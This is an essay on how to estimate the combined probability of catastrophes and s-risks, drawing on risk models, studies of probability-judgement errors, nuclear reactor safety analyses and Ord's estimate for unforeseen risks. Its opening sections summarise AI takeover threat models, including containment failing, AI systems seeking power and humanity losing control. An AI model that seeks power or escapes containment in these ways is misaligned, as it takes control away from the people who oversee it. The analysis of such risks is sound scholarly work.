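A catastrophe can be much more likely than any single chain of events leading to it if each step in the chain can happen in several ways. If three steps must all occur, and each has a 20% chance of happening by one particular route, a single chain of three such routes has a probability of 0.8%. If each step instead has four independent routes at 20%, the chance that a given step happens is 59%, and the chance that all three happen is 20.6%. Treating the 64 possible combinations of routes as independent scenarios, at 0.8% each, would give a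 total of 40%, which is too high because many of the combinations share routes.

Adding routes to some steps does not make a step with only one route more likely. If the catastrophe also required a fourth step with a 5% chance and no alternatives, the total would drop from 20.6% to 1%. Sotala concludes that people must deal with all the pathways. This is true of the alternatives within a step, but blocking every route to any one step would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. The steps may also not be independent. In Sotala's scenario of a gradual takeover, economic pressures lead companies to hand over both power and autonomy to AIs. A shared cause like this raises the chance that all the steps occur, just as a flood raises the chance that both pumps fail.

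Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out a similar structure as a fault tree for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Their tree has six conditions that must all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
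- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Below these conditions, the tree branches into alternatives. Somebody might build the first AI to a new design or by emulating a human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Several points also have a branch labelled "other" for possibilities that do not fit the named ones. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. They draw arrows to show how one intervention, such as a board that reviews risky research, could affect many branches.

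In some places Barrett and Baum are unsure whether to join the branches with "and" or "or". They consider four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI. Suppose each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. If any one measure would be enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a 0.8% chance. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does, and the chance rises to 76%. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each structure, and equal weights would give 38%. Better estimates for the individual measures would do little to reduce this uncertainty.

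The EA Forum's reference page on risk models contrasts a purely conjunctive model with a disjunctive one. Its conjunctive example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the chance of a particular kind of AI catastrophe by 2070. The argument has six premises: (1) it becomes possible to build AI systems that make plans and understand power; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) the loss of control is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

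Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones, so he can multiply the probabilities without assuming independence. The result was about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. Six premises at about 61% each would give 5%, so a conjunction can be improbable even if none of its steps is. Long chains are also prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, which is splitting an event into many stages and setting their probabilities too low. Carlsmith describes this argument as only one of many ways to worry about AI, so the estimate covers a single path and not the total.

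Nate Soares thinks disaster from artificial general intelligence is disjunctive, meaning that any of several conditions could lead to it. He lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive, and accepts that they are correlated because humanity's general competence affects them all. With ten requirements at 80% each, the chance of meeting all ten is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if humanity either meets them all or fails them all. However long the list is, the chance of survival therefore can't fall below the chance that humanity is competent enough to handle everything on it. Soares still considers disaster more than 90% likely, because he expects humanity to be about as competent with AI as it was with COVID.

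## Errors in judging combined chances and incomplete lists

Most people who hear the argument about s-risks judge the combined probability by intuition instead of calculating it, and Althaus and Gloor warn that their estimates will be too low. Psychologists have found errors that support this warning, but also errors that lead people to overestimate combined probabilities. A list of scenarios can cause both kinds of error.

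### Underestimating the chance of at least one

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a 1973 experiment in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet paid out if a single draw from a half-red bag came up red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if at least one of seven draws came up red from a bag with 10% red marbles, with the marble put back each time. By the complement rule, this bet has a 52% chance, yet most people preferred the single draw. Most also preferred a bet on drawing seven reds in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, a 48% chance, to the single draw.

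Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. People who start from 10% therefore end up too low, and people who start from 90% end up too high. On this account, somebody who hears that each of fifty independent scenarios has a 1% chance would start near 1% and stop well short of 39.5%, the chance that at least one of them happens.

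Bar-Hillel's bets differed by only two percentage points, so people's choices between them don't show how large the error is. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked participants to estimate the probability themselves. Participants imagined drawing 20 times, with replacement, from a jar of 20 marbles, one of them red. The chance of drawing red at least once is 64%, but the average answer was 42%. With 100 draws from 100 marbles, or 300 from 300, the correct answer is almost the same, but the average answer was 38%.

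The error disappeared when Yousif and Keil described the same problem as pressing a button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize each time. Participants' average estimate was close to the correct 63%. When another group had to divide 100% between no prize, one prize and several prizes, they gave 75% to winning at least one, which is too high. Yousif and Keil suspect that people take "1 in 100" to mean about one prize per hundred presses, unless something, such as putting the marble back, reminds them that each try is independent. Anchoring alone cannot explain the difference, because the starting number is the same in both versions.

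The button resembles a tiny yearly risk that recurs for thousands of years, and someone with the button intuition would overestimate the cumulative probability of such a risk. A list of different scenarios is less like either experiment, because its entries have different probabilities and nothing repeats. The marble results are therefore only indirect evidence that people underestimate the chance that at least one scenario on such a list happens.

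People can also dismiss a risk because they consider only one small part of it at a time. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of seat belts. Only about one in 100,000 car trips in the United States ended in a disabling injury, so leaving the belt off for any one trip seemed reasonable. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, however, the chance of at least one such injury was about 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

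### The disjunction fallacy

In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor make the stronger claim that most people judge a disjunction to be less likely than one of the events in it. This would be a contradiction, since "A or B" happens whenever A does. They cite Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*.

Bar-Hillel and Neter gave people short descriptions of cases and asked them to rank seven categories, some of which contained others, as South America contains Brazil. One group ranked the categories by how probable it was that the case belonged to each, another by which they would bet on, a third by which they would predict, and a fourth by how well the case suited each. All four groups ranked a narrow category above the broader one equally often, although this is a logical mistake only when ranking by probability or bets. They conclude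 that people judge probability by resemblance. A description that sounds typically Brazilian resembles "Brazil" more than it resembles "South America", so people rank Brazil as more probable.

This is a disjunction fallacy, because South America is "Brazil or Argentina or Chile" and so on. But participants did not have to combine the chances of several unlikely events. The result suggests that a vivid scenario, such as a sadistic dictator, might seem likelier than the abstract category "astronomical suffering". It does not show how far people underestimate a total when they are given the individual probabilities.

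*Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (1989), by Carlson and Yates, comes closer to what Althaus and Gloor need. They asked about 100 people to rank four events by likelihood: A, B, "A and B", and "A or B". In one problem, A was Walter Mondale carrying the South in the 1984 presidential election, and B was the film *Breakin'* being nominated for the best picture Oscar. Of the people who saw this unlikely pair, 64% ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts. The figure was 55% for another unlikely pair.

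Those rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the analysis left out anyone who gave two events the same rank, and somebody who ranked the events at random would make the error two times in three. In a second study with 174 students, however, the error rate was above 80%, higher than guessing would produce. Writing "A or B, or both" made no difference, so the students had not simply taken "or" to exclude both.

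The errors were consistent with people averaging the likelihoods of the two events. Suppose someone thinks A has a 10% chance and B has a 2% chance. The chance of "A or B" is at least 10%, but an even average gives 6%. For someone who averages, adding a far-fetched scenario to a plausible one makes the pair seem less likely. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Carlson and Yates cite two with many such errors and three with few. In one of those three, people who erred often gave "A or B" the same probability as the likelier event, which avoids a contradiction but is usually still too low.

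### Missing entries

People are also bad at judging what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault trees* (1978), an experiment about cars that fail to start. They gave college students a diagram of possible causes and asked how many of every 100 failures each would account for. One group's diagram had six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Another group's diagram omitted the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so those failures belonged under "other". The experimenters later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

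| Cause | Students, full list | Students, short list | Mechanics, full list | Mechanics, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 2.5% | – |
| Other | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

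If the students with the short list had allowed fully for the missing causes, their figure for "other" would have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it less than doubled. They gave most of the missing causes' share to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The mechanics' figure should have risen to 44.1% but rose less than halfway to that level, even though they knew that ignition systems fail.

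These targets come from the answers of people who saw the full list, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the two groups disagree but not which is nearer the truth. The short list may have made people forget the ignition, or the full list may have made them exaggerate it. Either way, the layout of the diagram changed the answer. Slovic and colleagues report a follow-up study that bears more directly on totals, in which people who saw a shortened diagram also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason.

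Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people do not think of the missing causes.
- Ambiguity: people put a missing cause under one of the named headings.
- Credibility: people assume that a competent author would have listed everything important.

The researchers varied the cover story to make the diagram more or less credible, and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. Availability was a general source of error, and ambiguity added to it when causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had firm ideas about what a credible diagram looks like.

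This is a problem for lists of s-risks. If misplaced trust in the author caused the error, a warning that the list is incomplete might be enough to correct it. But the instructions for the short diagram in the original experiment already told readers that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The missing causes were also ordinary ones that the students could have remembered with some effort, while readers of a list of s-risks cannot remember a risk that no one has thought of.

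### Imagination and optimism

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone who judges the danger of an expedition by imagining difficulties the party could not cope with. If many such difficulties are described vividly, the trip can seem exceedingly dangerous, whether or not they are likely. If some dangers are hard to imagine or never come to mind, the trip can seem much safer than it is.

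Risks without precedent are especially easy to miss. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never happened and treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible. Astronomical suffering has never happened either, and some of its possible victims, such as algorithms, are hard to picture.

But merely discussing an improbable danger can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste by going through every way it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience might conclude instead that a surprising number of things could go wrong. An author who presents a dozen s-risks and concedes that each is unlikely could leave readers with much the same impression.

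Althaus and Gloor add that optimism bias and wishful thinking can lead people to underestimate s-risks. Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance and severity of bad ones, while wishful thinking makes welcome outcomes seem more likely than unwelcome ones. They also point out that thinking about vast suffering is depressing, so people may avoid the subject and never learn the arguments.

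The examples of such optimism in *Facts vs. Fears* concern people's own lives. Most people consider themselves better drivers than average and more likely than average to live past 80. Slovic and colleagues suggest that experience encourages these beliefs, because even a bad driver completes trip after trip without an accident. Nobody has comparable experience of distant futures, so experience may not encourage the same optimism about them. Wishful thinking could still affect people's judgments, but only if they have thought about the distant future and have a preference about it.

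### Support theory and unpacking

The best-known account of how lists inflate judgements is support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If H is the description under consideration and A is the alternative, then

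judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support. Unpacking a description, by listing specific cases of it, tends to raise its support. It can remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make cases they already knew about more prominent.

Suppose someone gives "astronomical suffering" a support of 1 and "no astronomical suffering" a support of 19, and so judges the probability of astronomical suffering to be 1/20, or 5%. She then reads about five scenarios that would cause it, which raise its support to 3 and her judgement to 3/22, or about 14%. If she next read an equally detailed list of ways the future could avoid such suffering, and this tripled the support for the alternative to 57, her judgement would return to 3/60, or 5%.

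Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The others had a longer list, which separated appendicitis and two other diagnoses from "none of the above". They gave those three diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

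This result leaves open whether 50% was too low or 69% was too high. A second experiment, with 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, does not. It concerned a man who had just had a heart attack, and each doctor judged one of four possible outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

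Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in published studies. The error came from comparing one specific outcome with a vague "everything else". When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two average estimates added up to 99%.

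People who estimate s-risk scenarios one at a time are in the same position as the Tel Aviv doctors, because they describe each scenario in full without describing the rest of the future. Their estimates could easily be too high even if they are careful and know the subject.

In the car experiment, people also attributed about 30% more failures to a cause when it was listed as two parts than when it was undivided. If every further division had the same effect, a scenario split into eight variants would seem more than twice as likely as before. Lists can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to medical students. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

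### When a list lowers the judgement

Later experiments have found that unpacking does not always raise a judgement. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, varied how typical the named example was. They described a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, then asked three groups of participants about the same event in different words. One group judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, another that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third that she hated "horses or some other types of pets".

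Over a set of such problems, the average judgement was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example and 44.6% with an untypical one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people think of typical cases anyway, so naming one adds nothing, while naming an untypical case lowers the judgement. They had earlier found that people judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause". Idson, Krantz and colleagues also found deviations in both directions in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

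Giving each item a small probability can also make the overall outcome seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from flea bites. One group read that one kind of flea carried it, another read that seven kinds did, and a third read about the same seven kinds with a probability for each, such as 8%, that added up to 58%. All participants then marked how likely the infection seemed on a scale that the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

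| What participants read | Average score |
|---|---|
| 58% in total, one kind of flea | 56.2 |
| 58% in total, seven kinds of flea | 61.1 |
| 58% in total, seven kinds of flea with a probability for each | 47.9 |

The list without numbers raised the score, as support theory predicts, but the small numbers lowered it by more. In another experiment, adding a second cause with a probability of 0.001% to a first cause at 70% made a side effect seem less likely, although it slightly raised the true total. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small numbers make people dwell on why the outcome might not happen, and that people then combine these thoughts more by averaging than by adding. Carlson and Yates had found the same kind of blending in rankings.

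The effect of a list of s-risks on readers should therefore depend on how it is written. A list of familiar, vivid scenarios without numbers would probably raise readers' estimate of the total probability. A list that opens with suffering algorithms, or that puts "0.1%" beside every entry, could make astronomical suffering seem less likely than no list would.

### Many stages and many scenarios

Explicit calculation avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In the multiple-stage fallacy, a forecaster slightly underestimates the probability of each of many stages, and the errors compound when she multiplies. If ten stages each have a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten is 35%. A forecaster who puts each stage at 80% gets 11%. Her error is hard to notice because 80% seems reasonable for a stage that will probably happen. People may also forget to assume, when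 judging each stage, that all the earlier ones have happened. Later stages can be much likelier on that assumption.

The same thing can happen in reverse with a disjunction. If someone judges each of fifty independent scenarios to have a 1% chance when the true figure is 0.1%, she puts the chance of at least one happening at 39.5% instead of 4.9%. Each error is less than one percentage point and would be hard to notice in a single scenario, but she makes it fifty times.

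A forecaster can make this overestimate unintentionally, and without overestimating every scenario. Suppose that five of the fifty scenarios each have a 1% chance and the other 45 each have a 0.01% chance. The true combined chance is 5.3%. A forecaster who is reluctant to write down any figure below 1% will arrive at 39.5%, with the excess coming from the 45 less likely scenarios.

Both fallacies come from estimates that are wrong in the same direction, not from multiplying or combining probabilities. Someone who sets the probabilities of fifty scenarios too low will underestimate the total just as badly. The reverse fallacy is harder to detect in writing about s-risks than the multiple-stage fallacy in chains like Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith published a figure for every premise. An author who says only that the scenarios are disjunctive leaves readers to supply their own figures, which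 nobody can check.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than one of its parts because the combination fits their picture of the situation better. Adding steps or details to a scenario can thus make it more convincing while making it less probable. Anchoring also leads people to overestimate the probability of conjunctions, as in the bet on seven reds in a row.

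Errors within scenarios and errors across scenarios can therefore push an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that five independent scenarios each have four steps at 30%, like the dictator scenario. Each scenario then has a 0.8% chance, and the chance that at least one occurs is 4%. A reader who anchors on the 30% might give each scenario a 5% chance, which would imply a total of 23%. If she then anchored on the 5% and estimated the total at only 10%, she would have underestimated the total implied by her own figures, but her estimate would still be more than double the true risk.

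### Probabilities far below 1%

People are poor at judging probabilities as small as 1% or 0.1%. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, reports that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. According to figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, botulism killed about two Americans a year, but people's average estimate was 183. Heart disease killed about 738,000, but the average estimate was about 24,000. If this pattern holds for s-risks, people will tend to overestimate the probability of very improbable scenarios.

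How a question is asked can affect people's estimates as much as what they know. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their average was 4,800, or six per 100,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, a larger ratio than that between a 1% scenario and a 0.02% scenario.

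Arbitrary numbers can also act as anchors. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An author who illustrates the combined risk with scenarios at 1% each, a number chosen only for convenience, may anchor readers' estimates in the same way.

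Sceptics who choose extremely small figures may be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. People were wrong 27% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 10% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Judging causes of death is different from forecasting, but the result is a reason to distrust an s-risk estimate of one in a million that comes without an argument.

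Breaking a scenario into steps replaces one tiny probability with several moderate ones, which are easier to think about, but it also exposes the estimate to the multiple-stage fallacy. A partial safeguard is to estimate the probability both directly and step by step, and to look for a mistake if the answers differ by a factor of ten or more.

### With and without a list

People who have never seen a list of s-risks will probably underestimate the total probability of astronomical suffering. They have no examples to recall, the category is abstract, and nothing prompts them to consider several routes to the same outcome. Many of them will have no estimate at all, rather than a low one, because the question has never come up.

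For someone reading a list, the greater danger is that the listed scenarios will look too likely, especially if they are vivid, finely divided and presented without numbers, and if she estimates them one by one. She will also tend to allow too little for missing scenarios, so part of her estimate may be too high and part too low. The size of each error is uncertain because the experiments asked about marbles, cars, diseases and news events, not about an outcome without precedent.

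Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and readers of s-risk lists could do the same. The ways astronomical suffering might not happen can be listed too: civilisation might end early or never spread beyond Earth, computers might be unable to suffer, or the people in power might care enough to prevent it. Somebody who has spent an hour on scenarios that lead to astronomical suffering should give these comparable attention before estimating its probability.

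## How much probability to leave for unlisted scenarios

Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios on a list gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them occurs. It gives no upper limit on the chance of astronomical suffering unless the list covers every way such suffering could come about. Suppose five listed scenarios have a combined probability of at most 0.1%. If a sixth, which nobody has described, has a probability of 5%, the chance of astronomical suffering is at least 5%.

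Anyone can make a list exhaustive by adding "something else" as the last entry, much as Barrett and Baum added branches labelled "other" to their fault tree. But adding the entry doesn't show how probable it is. That probability is the unlisted remainder, the chance that astronomical suffering comes about in a way not on the list.

How much the remainder matters depends on its share of the total. If listed and unlisted scenarios never occur together, the total is the listed probability divided by the share that is listed. For a listed probability of 1%, the results are:

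| Unlisted share of the total | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 18% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

Baumann suspects that his examples make up only a small fraction of s-risks, which would fit the 90% row. The last row shows the limit of such claims, since someone who gives the listed scenarios a 1% probability and believes they are a hundredth of the total risk must also believe that astronomical suffering is certain.

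The remainder also depends on how broadly the entries are worded. Baumann's three categories (incidental, agential and natural) leave out almost nothing, so a list of them would have a remainder near zero. But "incidental s-risks" is nearly as hard to assess as "something else". *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay about threats to humanity's long-term potential, describes an attempt to list every category of them. The attempt ended after about a dozen entries, such as extinction through molecules that disable the machinery of cells. Categories that broad give too little detail to assess, and a detailed list would probably be too long to finish.

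### Counting the types seen only once

Statisticians have a good method for estimating how much a list is missing when the list comes from repeated observations. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number whose type has appeared only once, then

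P(next observation is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a chemical plant has recorded 100 incidents, and 30 of them were each the only incident of their type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30%.

To see why, pick any of the 100 incidents and imagine that it came last. It would have been of a new type only if no other incident shared its type, which is true of 30 of them. If the next incident is like the earlier ones in this respect, it has a 30% chance of being of a new type. The method doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many more butterfly species they would find in another two years of trapping.

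There are no observations of astronomical suffering, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. A list of scenarios can't replace a sample. Five scenarios that each appear once would give an estimate of 100%. If twenty articles then repeated the same five, the estimate would fall to 0%, even though nobody would have learned anything about the future.

If we use smaller historical disasters to estimate what share of future cases will be of a new type, the result depends on how a historian sorts them. The estimate is 100% if she treats each of 100 atrocities as unique, and 0% if she sorts them all into wars, famines and persecutions. The method also assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but most s-risk scenarios need technology that no past disaster involved. Even a good estimate would not give the chance that any cases will occur.

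### What reactor engineers missed

Another approach is to look at how earlier lists of dangers turned out. Nuclear engineers have made some of the most careful ones. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and picked out the relatively few that seemed to matter. It estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

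The Commission then asked outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. On missing entries, they wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense". They thought the useful standard was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions.

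The reviewers disagreed about whether the study met that standard. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others pointed out that nobody had since found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and that few signs of one had appeared in several hundred reactor-years. They concluded that unidentified sequences might add anything from a small amount to a small multiple of the estimate, but would not raise it tenfold. If the true figure were twice the estimate, the unlisted share would be 50%. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify so much confidence about the sum of many known and unknown sequences.

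The possible exception was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump too small for the job, but workers repaired the valves in time. The Reactor Safety Study did not single out fire as an important cause of accidents, and engineers later built detailed models of it. Lewis and colleagues also warned that when a great many rare events are possible, one of them occurring need not be mysterious.

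Engineers also found a larger gap when a French analysis around 1990 concluded that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or at low power could, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, 2016). An analyst who considered only full power could thus have missed about half the total risk.

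### Predicted and observed accidents

Siu and colleagues also compare estimates from models with the accident record. Here are the main figures, as accidents with core damage per 100,000 reactor-years:

| Basis | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models of US plants | 5 | 0.4 to 10, depending on the plant |
| US record: one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | 30 | 1 to 80 |
| World record: six accidents in about 15,400 reactor-years | 40 | 20 to 70 |

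The US record is consistent with the models. At 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one US accident over the period covered was 17%, and one happened, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The worldwide record fits less well, because the expected number of accidents at the same rate was 0.8 and there were six. Three of the six were at Fukushima and had the same cause, but even if they count as one, the chance of four or more accidents is below 1%.

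*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) concludes with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions. Siu and colleagues object that such comparisons treat all reactors as alike, although designs differ between countries and plants have improved after each accident. This is a good reason not to apply the worldwide accident rate to a US plant today. It is weaker evidence that the models are complete, because analysts typically don't quantify "unknown unknowns". *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) finds the models weak at estimating the overall level of risk and recommends using accident statistics alongside them.

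Even if the models were too optimistic by a factor of eight, missing entries need not be the reason. The two accidents that could best test the 1975 list mostly involved dangers that were on it:

- At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost coolant through a small opening and the operators responded badly. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk.
- At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant. The 1975 study had considered tsunamis and dismissed them as negligible, on the grounds that designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect.

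The study did not cover Soviet reactors, so Chernobyl is not a test of its list or its estimates. Browns Ferry comes closest to a kind of accident the study did not list, and the core survived. So the record is better evidence that experts underestimate the dangers they know about than that they fail to list the important ones.

Analysts also erred in the opposite direction. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to the reviewers, judged the 1975 average 12 times too high and the error margins 13 times too small. In 1982 the same company found the 1975 probabilities too low, and an industry institute answered that the company's new figures were 30 times too high. When the listed entries are this uncertain, doubling them to account for missing ones is a minor correction.

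People who list s-risk scenarios are in a worse position than Rasmussen's team, which had blueprints, failure statistics and a machine that people had designed. The unlisted share is therefore probably larger for s-risks than it was for reactors, but nobody can calculate how much larger from the reactor record.

### Toby Ord's entry for unforeseen risks

Where there is no record, an expert can set aside a share of the probability for unlisted scenarios. The best-known example is in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, rather than of astronomical suffering, in the next hundred years.

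| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other known risks from human activity, such as lasting dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Seven further causes together, from nuclear war to exploding stars | 1 in 300 |

Ord gives unforeseen risks 33 times the probability he gives nuclear war. Unforeseen risks make up about 18% of the sum of his entries, so including them raises the total by only about a fifth. He says any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the probability of unforeseen risks could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

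Ord's main argument is historical. If scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the following century, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, and there were no computers or genetic engineering. The idea that people could warm the climate dates from 1896 but had little support before the 1960s. Even after a danger exists, people can take decades to see how it works. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, but nobody thought of nuclear winter until the early 1980s. Ord adds that the discovery of new existential risks has not slowed.

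This argument seems to justify a much larger entry than the one Ord chose. On his figures, AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change account for 86% of the probability he gives to all named risks. A forecaster in 1930 who agreed with him about the total would have had to put about 86% of it under "something else". According to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord didn't go higher mainly because he expects humanity to protect itself better by the time unknown technologies arrive. People today also look for such risks deliberately, which hardly anyone did in 1930.

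None of those four catastrophes has happened, so the 86% compares Ord's beliefs with what people in 1930 could have believed. It doesn't measure how often "something else" turned out to be the cause. The essay also considers whether new risks look worse than old ones only because people know less about them. Someone who had just learned about asteroids might find extinction by impact quite plausible, until she considered that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. Nobody can correct a first impression of AI or engineered pandemics in that way. The essay finds this objection not particularly compelling, because modern technology makes most of history a poor guide.

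Another objection is that smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so if unforeseen causes had a 3% chance of ending humanity's prospects this century, we might expect to see smaller unforeseen disasters already. But a technology that doesn't exist yet can't have caused small disasters, and some dangers may have no small version, such as a physics experiment that would destroy the whole planet at once.

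*Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's total of one in six, but it concentrates on AI and engineered pandemics rather than his entry for unforeseen risks. This is understandable, since the entry offers little to examine except Ord's judgement. The few other estimates differ widely. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave unknown causes 0.1%, a thirty-third of Ord's figure. They gave AI a range of 0 to 10%, and their figure for unknown causes was more than three times the sum of all their other named risks. A 2018 survey found no other estimate that included unknown risks.

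These shares imply very different totals for s-risks. If the listed scenarios together have a probability of 1%, Ord's 18% gives a total of 1.2%, and the 86% for 1930 gives about 7%. There is no strong reason to apply either share to s-risks, especially since an unforeseen development could end civilisation without causing astronomical suffering. People who estimate the probability of "something else" by intuition may also set it too low, as students and mechanics did when given a shortened list of reasons why a car won't start.

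### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science met the same problem when they asked how to assign probabilities to theories. In 1970 Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the claim that none of the theories proposed so far is true. The catch-all is needed because probabilities must add up to 100%, and scientists can rarely be sure that anyone has proposed the right theory. But Shimony doubted that it made sense to give the catch-all a definite probability.

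The catch-all's probability is hard to set at the start and hard to revise as evidence comes in. Suppose a detective suspects the butler, the cook or "somebody else", and finds a large muddy footprint. To update her suspicions by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she must judge for each suspect how likely such a print would be if that suspect were guilty. She can measure the butler's and the cook's shoes. But "somebody else" could be a burglar with large feet or a niece with small ones, so the probability of the print depends on which other people she has in mind.

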